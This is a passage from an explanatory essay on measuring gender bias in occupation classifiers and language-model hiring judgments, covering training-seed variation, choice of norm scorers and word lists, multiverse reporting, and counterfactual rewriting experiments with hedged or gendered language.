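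Comparing each model with its own earlier version makes it easier to detect a change despite this variation. Sellam and colleagues gave each of the 25 models additional training on text with randomly swapped pronouns. Afterwards the bias correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the original range. But the paired comparison showed an average drop from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

### Different training data

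A company that retrains its classifier next year will probably also have different training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, imitated this by drawing bootstrap samples from the training data, training a model on each, and testing all the models on the same people. They then calculated each person's self-consistency, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, make the same prediction. If $B_1$ of $B$ models predict yes and $B_0$ predict no, then

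$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

If 101 models split 90 to 11 on a prediction, the probability that two of them chosen at random agree is 0.80. If they split 51 to 50, it is just under 0.5, so the prediction depends almost entirely on which model the company happens to use.

One of their datasets was COMPAS, which researchers often use to study predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. With 101 models, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 models gave a different prediction from the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to 0.5. Yet the average differences in error rates between racial groups were relatively small. Classifiers can therefore do well on a group fairness measure while many individual decisions are arbitrary.

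Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard datasets for fair yes-or-no classification are close to fair once this arbitrariness is taken into account, even without any intervention. Word-count classifiers should be more stable on the biographies than on COMPAS because the training set is much larger, with about 258,000 people. Small occupations are the likely exception. For example, only about 900 of the training biographies are of rappers, so a new sample could noticeably change the weights of rare words.

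Self-consistency also reveals something that $r_c$ leaves out. The correlation among women surgeons could be −0.20 after every retraining even if different women ended up with the lowest scores each time. The pattern would be stable, but a particular woman's rejection might not be. (High self-consistency isn't a sign of accuracy, since all the models can make the same mistake.)

### Newer language models

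The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to follow instructions, with three random seeds each. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general-knowledge test did. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

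Averaging over the seeds recovered part of the pattern, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 between the averages and the scores of the original developers' versions. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they account for only 24% and 35% of the variation. A closer match may have been impossible, because the team used a cheaper training method and each original model was a single run. They also found that models sharing the same pretraining had more similar biases than models sharing the same instruction data. This fits the large differences between the 25 versions of BERT, although few of the 32 biases concern gender.

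A trained language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks its words partly at random. In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) asked two models the same questions in Filipino 50 times. When they asked who was being emotional and the text did not make it clear, the bias score ranged from 1 (always the woman) to −1 (always the man), with averages of 0.57 for one model and 0.22 for the other.

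Each stereotype's score came from 8 to 200 questions, so some of this range may be due to scores based on few questions. Averaging 50 runs removes most of the randomness in the answers, but every run uses the same questions, so averaging can't correct for a poor choice of them.

### Two norm scorers and four surgeons

Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each norm score falls, whereas $r_c$ depends on the order of the scores. Two scorers can therefore be equally accurate and still rank the same women differently. Suppose that one has learned mainly from mentions of family and the other mainly from how warmly people describe their work:

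| Surgeon | What her biography contains | Family scorer | Warmth scorer | Surgeon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No family; volunteering and mentoring | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | A brief mention of family; a plain list of posts | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | Her husband; a warm account of her patients | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D | Her husband and children; one line on mentoring | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

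Both scorers correctly predict "she" for three of the four women. They produce the same four numbers in a different order, so any measure of how well they predict the pronoun would rate them equally. But the correlation with the surgeon score is −1 for the family scorer and 0 for the warmth scorer, so an auditor would report a strong bias with the first and none with the second.

Unlike random noise, which tends to shrink a correlation, a scorer that measures something else can make it disappear or change its sign.

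Real scorers can also differ a lot. The norm scorer that Cheng and colleagues built was correct on 68% of biographies. Another scorer with the same accuracy would disagree with it on 64% of biographies if the two never got the same one wrong, and on 44% if their mistakes were unrelated.

Even scorers that usually agree can give opposite results when the effect is small. If one scorer gives a correlation of $r$, another is certain to give a correlation with the same sign only if the correlation between the two scorers is above

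$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

To guarantee the same sign, two scorers must correlate above 0.98 when $r_c$ is −0.20, and above 0.995 when the correlation is about 0.10, as it is among women professors. These are worst cases, and most pairs of scorers would agree on the sign at lower values. But neither 68% accuracy nor a correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings of 600 words comes close to ruling out a reversal.

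Cheng and colleagues' norm scorer and some of their classifiers both use averaged embeddings, which could account for part of the association. Switching to a scorer based on word counts would also test this. If the shared embeddings do contribute, the switch should raise ρ for the word-count classifiers and lower it for the embedding classifiers.

### Fixed lists of words

An auditor can count words from a fixed list instead of training a scorer. Psychologists distinguish agentic words, which concern ambition and independence, from communal words, which concern warmth and helping others. Stereotypes link agentic traits to men and communal traits to women. A simple score is the number of communal words minus the number of agentic ones, divided by the length of the biography.

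The list has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on the data, because it contains only words that someone chose. A learned scorer can pick up "knee", "softball" or the name of a women's college if it helps to predict the pronoun. The list is therefore better suited to testing the specific claim that a classifier rewards a masculine way of describing oneself.

A measure based on trait words may also miss most of the differences between women's and men's writing. In the German résumés that Leininger and colleagues studied, women and men showed no consistent difference in their use of trait words, even though trained models could predict gender.

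Short biographies make this worse. If one word in a hundred is on the list, a biography of 72 words has a 49% chance of containing none of them (0.99 to the power of 72). Nearly half of the women would then tie at zero, and the rank correlation would depend mostly on the other women. A list also doesn't remove the problem of job content, because a word such as "caring" can describe a nurse's duties.

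Measured bias can also depend on features of the words that researchers choose to represent a social group. Maria Antoniak and David Mimno showed this in *Bad Seeds* (2021), using lists of such "seed" words from earlier studies and three collections of English text. Researchers often reuse lists that others developed for a different purpose, and Antoniak and Mimno argue that they should document and test the lists first. For biographies, a list with many family words would mostly measure who mentions a family, even if it were labelled "feminine language".

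### Changing the test itself

When an audit rewrites texts, the choice of new wording is also part of the measure. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested whether this choice affected the results by generating new versions of about 1,300 résumés with three random seeds. The same model judged the résumés each time, so only the rewriting could change the results.

They tested nine attributes, including race, gender and the ability to speak Spanish. Every effect had the same sign with all three seeds, but the standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.64 percentage points, about a third of the average effect of 1.9 points. One of the gender effects was 2.0 points with two seeds and only 0.2 with the third. The sign was also stable for the five attributes that the main audit had not flagged as hidden biases, so a stable sign is not enough to show that a bias is important.

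The wording of a question can matter more than this. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight language models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five wordings of the same question. The answer changed in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype. Some of this was variation between runs. In a comparison with three answers each, 10.5% changed when the wording differed and 6.3% changed when the researchers repeated the same question.

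Gan and colleagues also compared ways of choosing 200 answers per model. When all 200 used a single template, the bias score was off by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When the answers were drawn at random from 360 templates, the average error was 1.9 points. The researchers measured error against the average over all of their own templates, which may not be the true level of bias.

### Combining training runs, scorers and samples

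An auditor can study all these sources of variation together with a crossed design, which combines every classifier with every scorer:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the scorers. They could be averaged embeddings, word counts, a language model trained to predict the pronoun, and a list of agentic and communal words.
2. Draw 20 bootstrap samples of the training biographies and train an occupation classifier on each, with a new random seed every time.
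3. Score the same test biographies with every model and calculate ρ for all 80 combinations of classifier and scorer.
4. Draw 28 occupations with replacement, recalculate all 80 values from that draw, and repeat this 10,000 times.

The auditor has to train only 23 models, because the word list needs no training and the resampling reuses existing scores.

Leaving out one source of variation can make a weak result look strong. Sellam and colleagues compared BERT models trained on pronoun-swapped text from the start to models that received it only at the end of training. The average bias correlation was 0.19 for the first group and 0.26 for the second. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the apparent advantage of starting early could easily be due to chance.

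The design also shows where more effort would help. Suppose that ρ has a standard deviation of 0.07 between training runs and 0.10 between scorers, with another 0.04 that depends on the particular combination, and that the choice of occupations adds a sampling error of 0.12. If these sources are independent, the standard error of an average over 20 runs and 4 scorers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07^2}{20} + \frac{0.10^2}{4} + \frac{0.04^2}{80} + 0.12^2} = 0.13$$

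With one run and one scorer, it would be 0.18. With 200 runs and the same four scorers, it would still be 0.13, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 28 occupations. The formula also treats the four scorers as a random sample of all reasonable ones, but they are the ones the auditor thought of, so their results are more informative separately than as an average.

### Reporting the spread

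With 80 results to choose from, an auditor could easily pick one that supports a preferred conclusion. If 20 training runs give values that vary around 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest will typically be about 0.59 and the lowest about 0.21, and neither fairly summarizes the runs.

The remedy is to publish all the combinations, an approach that social scientists call multiverse analysis. Here is a possible summary with made-up results:

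| Norm scorer | Median ρ over 20 training runs | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.78 |
| Word counts | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| Language model | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Agentic and communal words | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.21 |

In this example, retraining matters much less than the choice of scorer. The association nearly vanishes when the auditor counts only agentic and communal words. This is the most important finding, and reporting only the average of the four medians, 0.41, would obscure it.

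The last row could mean that the classifiers respond to family words or job content rather than to a masculine or feminine way of describing oneself. It could also mean that too few biographies contain any of the listed words. To test the second explanation, the auditor could recalculate all four rows using only women whose biographies contain at least one listed word. If the other scorers still gave a high ρ for these women and the list did not, a lack of listed words would be a much less likely explanation.

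## Does changing the gendered language change the decision?

Deleting words from a biography removes information as well as style, and a correlation among real women can come from differences in their work. An auditor can avoid both problems by rewriting each biography to state the same facts in different language, then giving both versions to the same model. If the score changes, something in the rewriting caused it. Specialisation can't explain the change, because both versions give the same specialty, such as breast surgery.

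To conclude that gendered language caused the change, the auditor also has to assume that both versions state the same facts, read like something a person would write, and do not differ in any other way that affects the score. No study appears to have rewritten the biographies like this, so the evidence comes from recent experiments on other kinds of text.

### When a rewrite changes too much

Auditors usually have a language model rewrite the texts, and it tends to change more than they asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) studied this problem in tests of reward models, which score the answers of other language models. For example, when GPT-4o rewrote a text to change its sentiment, it nearly always corrected typos too.

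Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose a surgeon's biography in a masculine style contains typos and scores 0.70. Feminine wording lowers the score by 0.10 and correcting the typos raises it by 0.05, so the feminine rewrite scores 0.65. Comparing it with the original gives an effect of only −0.05. If the model then rewrites the new version back into a masculine style, the result has no typos and scores 0.75. The difference between the two rewrites is −0.10, the true effect of the wording. If $F$ is the feminine rewrite, $M$ the masculine one and $Y$ the surgeon score, then

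$$\text{effect} = Y\big(F(x)\big) - Y\big(M(F(x))\big)$$

This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the effect of the wording. It fails if the feminine rewrite adds 40 words and the masculine one cuts them, because the two rewrites still differ in length.

### The same request in two styles

In *It's How You Ask* (August 2026), Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field took 427 requests that people had made to chatbots: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, based on research into how women and men write. The women's style had more hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words such as "we" and "our". The men's style was more direct and used "I" more often than "we".

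Three people compared 60 of the rewritten requests with the originals and judged, by majority vote, that 57 still asked for the same thing. The researchers then gave both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models from Google, Meta and Mistral. For emails, all four models used shorter words and wrote easier text when the request was in the women's style. The pattern was weaker for job applications and mostly absent for the few resignation letters. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal.

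The differences were small. In a repeat of the experiment, GPT-4's job applications required a reading level of about grade 13.3 after requests in the women's style and 13.7 after those in the men's style. According to the paper's abstract, responses to women's language were also shorter, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails, and not in the repeat. The responses didn't differ significantly in politeness or in how authoritative they sounded.

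The repeat also told the model to sign off with a common female or male name. The names had no significant effect on any measure, but the effects of style were similar to before, so an audit that changed only names would have missed the style effects.

However, the two styles differ in more than the researchers intended. One original request was for a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. The version in the men's style has 18 words, and the version in the women's style has 64. The longer version also includes an instruction to bring out "her passion for the water", although the original didn't mention the instructor's gender. The added "her" reflects the instructions for the women's style, which were to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her". Some of the effect could therefore come from explicit gender words.

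People also rated the women's style as less realistic, giving it an average of 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the men's style and 4.37 for real requests. A model might respond differently to unnatural text regardless of its gender associations.

Gender differences are much harder to detect in people's own writing than in rewritten text. Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, collected programming requests from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more hedges and personal pronouns, but a model trained to predict the writer's gender was right only 60% of the time. Van Koevering and Field used the internal representations of a small Llama model to tell their two rewritten styles apart with 98.8% accuracy. The tasks differ, but the rewrites probably exaggerate how differently women and men write. Janzen and colleagues also found no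 difference in quality between the code that models generated for direct and indirect requests.

### Is the model only copying the style?

An informal request might get an informal response simply because the model imitates its user. Van Koevering and Field tested this by using each property of the request, such as its formality, to predict the same property of GPT-4's response. The predictions explained at most 34% of the variation between responses, and at most 8% for formality, politeness and authority. They concluded that imitation can't account for the differences.

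This is weaker evidence than it seems, because imitation could explain little of the variation between individual responses and still explain a small average difference. The email requests in the two styles differed by 15 points in formality, and the responses differed by 2.9. The standardised slope between the two was 0.285, which means that a request one standard deviation more formal got a response 0.285 standard deviations more formal. If the standard deviation of the responses is about two-thirds (0.68) that of the requests, this slope predicts a difference of

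$$0.285 \times 0.68 \times 15 = 2.9$$

That is the whole observed difference. It doesn't prove imitation either, since any other effect of the style would also have contributed to the slope. A better test would use equally formal requests in both styles.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through the number of hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives in the response. For example, emails written for the women's style contained about 0.5 more hedges on average, so if each hedge made an email 0.8 points easier to read, hedges would account for 0.4 points of the difference in readability. The researchers repeated such calculations on 2,000 bootstrap resamples and found that these copied features explained part of the effect for only a few measures.

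This rules out the simplest kind of copying, but a model could still imitate sentence length or a casual tone, which the four features don't capture. The analysis also assumes that nothing else affects both the hedges and the readability of a response.

Even if the effect is real, the experiment did not test whether it changes hiring decisions. The closest it came was a small test in which GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own responses on how competent the author seemed. It chose the response to the men's style 25 times and the response to the women's style 11 times, with 67 ties and two unusable answers.

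### Masculine and feminine job postings

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the language of the job posting rather than the language describing the candidate. They wrote 20 postings with agentic words such as "competitive" and 20 with communal words such as "supportive". Six small open models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate whose profile stated their gender and almost nothing else.

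| Posting | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |
| Communal minus agentic | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The difference in scores between agentic and communal postings was highly significant for women and not significant for men (p = 0.23). Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language penalises women, but women scored only 0.13 points below men on the agentic postings. Most of the contrast comes from the communal postings, where women scored 0.42 points higher.

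The two p-values also don't show that the effect differs between women and men. A result can be significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in the other even if the effects are almost equal. The researchers would need to test the difference between the two effects, which is 0.55, and they don't.

Each average comes from six models scoring the same 20 postings, so its 120 scores aren't independent. A better test would average the women's score minus the men's score over the six models for each posting, giving 20 values for the agentic postings and 20 for the communal ones. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is 0.5 × √(2/20), or 0.16, and 0.55 is clearly significant. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the standard error is 0.32 and the result isn't significant.

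To find out which part of the posting mattered, the researchers also showed the models the title and the description separately. With only the description, the effect was 0.69 points for women and 0.28 for men, and again only the women's was significant. With only the title, neither effect was significant. When the models played a job seeker rating their own interest, the women's effect shrank to 0.12 and was no longer significant.

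The description therefore seems to matter more than the title, but this doesn't show that its style is the cause. The agentic postings were for jobs such as regional director, and the communal ones were for jobs such as patient care coordinator. A description can reveal the kind of work without the title, so the models may have been matching women to care work rather than responding to words like "supportive". In a separate experiment on race, the researchers wrote two versions of each posting with the same title. The same design would have made the gender comparison much more informative.

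### Hedging in job interviews

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, came closer to testing directly whether a candidate's style affects selection. They wrote answers to 100 interview questions for software engineers, used GPT-4o to produce versions with and without hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps", and checked by hand that both versions contained the same information. Seven language models then scored sets of ten answers on a five-point scale and decided whether the candidate should advance. Each model did this 20 times for each style.

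All seven models scored the confident answers higher, with an average of 3.276 compared with 2.610 for the hedged answers. The hedged scores are about 20% lower (the paper gives the drop as 25.6%, but that uses the hedged score as the base). The models also rejected the hedged candidates more often.

This is good evidence that hedging can affect a decision, but weaker evidence about differences between women and men. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research on real job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. Suppose the hedged answers in the experiment contained 60 hedges per 1,000 words and the effect is proportional to their number. The average penalty would then be 0.67 × 1.8/60, or 0.02 points, larger for women than for men. The penalty could still matter a great deal for individual women and men who hedge far more than average.

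The hedging study covered only software engineering, so its results fit a general preference for confident answers as well as they fit a reward for conforming to the norms of an occupation. The two explanations differ for female-dominated jobs, where hedging would be an advantage if conformity were rewarded.

### Hobbies on anonymous résumés

Tan and colleagues did compare different occupations, but they added gendered hobbies and activities to résumés instead of rewriting their style. They divided the résumés into eight groups by gender and ethnicity. When 18 models scored each résumé separately, résumés with men's markers ranked higher than those with women's markers in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight. When the models instead compared each résumé with a version without markers, résumés with men's markers did better for Chinese and Caucasian candidates but worse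 for Indian and Malay candidates. The direction of the gender effect can therefore depend on how a company uses the model.

Activities can also be evidence of ability. A recruiter might reasonably think that belonging to a robotics club shows technical interest. The researchers reply that the groups ranked in a similar order for male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral jobs, so relevance to the job is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

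The same result counts against a simple version of the gender-norm explanation, but it isn't decisive, because ethnicity affected the overall order more than gender did and could hide a modest change in the gender gap.

### Why name swaps can give the opposite answer

In audits that change only the name, current models often favour women. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 13 models 48,048 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a woman's name and the other a man's. GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave men a positive decision 1.92 percentage points more often. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

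Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a similar preference with Japanese résumés. On a ten-point scale, five models gave women an average of 0.16 points more than men with the same résumé. Hiding the name removed nearly all of the difference, and the researchers concluded that the name was the main source of information about gender. The name had to be the main source in this experiment because the paired résumés were otherwise identical. The experiment therefore can't show whether real women's and men's résumés would still get different scores with the names hidden.

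The direction also depends on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024, using names and pronouns to signal gender. Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most models offered them lower pay. Some swap results may be partly artefacts of the test. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and a preference for one list position were about as large as the demographic effects.

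A model can favour women's names and still penalise feminine writing. Suppose it adds 0.16 points for a woman's name and subtracts 0.60 for a feminine style, which 70% of women and 30% of men use. A name swap would show a 0.16-point advantage for women. But women lose an average of 0.42 points for style and men lose 0.18, so women score 0.08 points lower on average, even with the name bonus. Women who use the feminine style also score lower than women who don't, because all women get the same bonus.

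*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) demonstrated this limitation with the occupation biographies. The researchers trained a word-count classifier and set its weights for explicit gender words to zero. Swapping those words could no longer change any prediction, so a swap test found no bias in any occupation, but most occupations still had a gap in true positive rate between real women and men. In a neural classifier, the two measures indicated bias in opposite directions for DJs and pastors. As in the deletion tests, the remaining gap could come from either gendered style or job content.

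### Confidence, clarity and length

The strongest reason to doubt the rewriting experiments is that gendered style is hard to separate from other qualities. "The operation will work" and "I think the operation will probably work" make different claims. An interviewer who prefers the first answer may be responding to the speaker's certainty, which can be relevant to the job. Kharchenko and colleagues tried to write hedges that didn't suggest a lack of knowledge, but a model may still treat them as a sign of it.

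The models' own explanations fit this objection. Llama 70B praised the candidate's clarity in eight of 11 interviews with confident answers and in none of the 11 with hedged answers. Across six models, the explanations criticised a lack of detail in 90% of the hedged interviews and 80% of the confident ones, although both versions contained the same information. These explanations are only suggestive, since a model's stated reason may not be what determined its score.

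Tan and colleagues found that the number of characters in a résumé didn't predict the outcome, so length probably doesn't explain their results. Length is harder to rule out for hedges. Adding them almost always makes an answer longer and removing them makes it shorter, so rewriting twice wouldn't separate the effect of hedging from the effect of length.

A third version of each text would help separate the effect of hedging from that of length. The auditor could add neutral words to the confident answer until it was as long as the hedged one. If the confident answer scored 3.28, the hedged one 2.61 and the padded one 2.90, then length or wordiness would account for 0.38 of the 0.67-point difference, more than half. The auditor could also change one feature at a time. Replacing "good" with "lovely" barely changes a sentence's length or certainty, so an effect of such words would be harder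 to attribute to confidence.

If perceived confidence explained the whole penalty for hedging, the wording would still have caused the lower score, and people who hedge more would still be at a disadvantage. But the experiment would then support a different explanation, that the model treats cautious language as a sign of incompetence in anyone who uses it.
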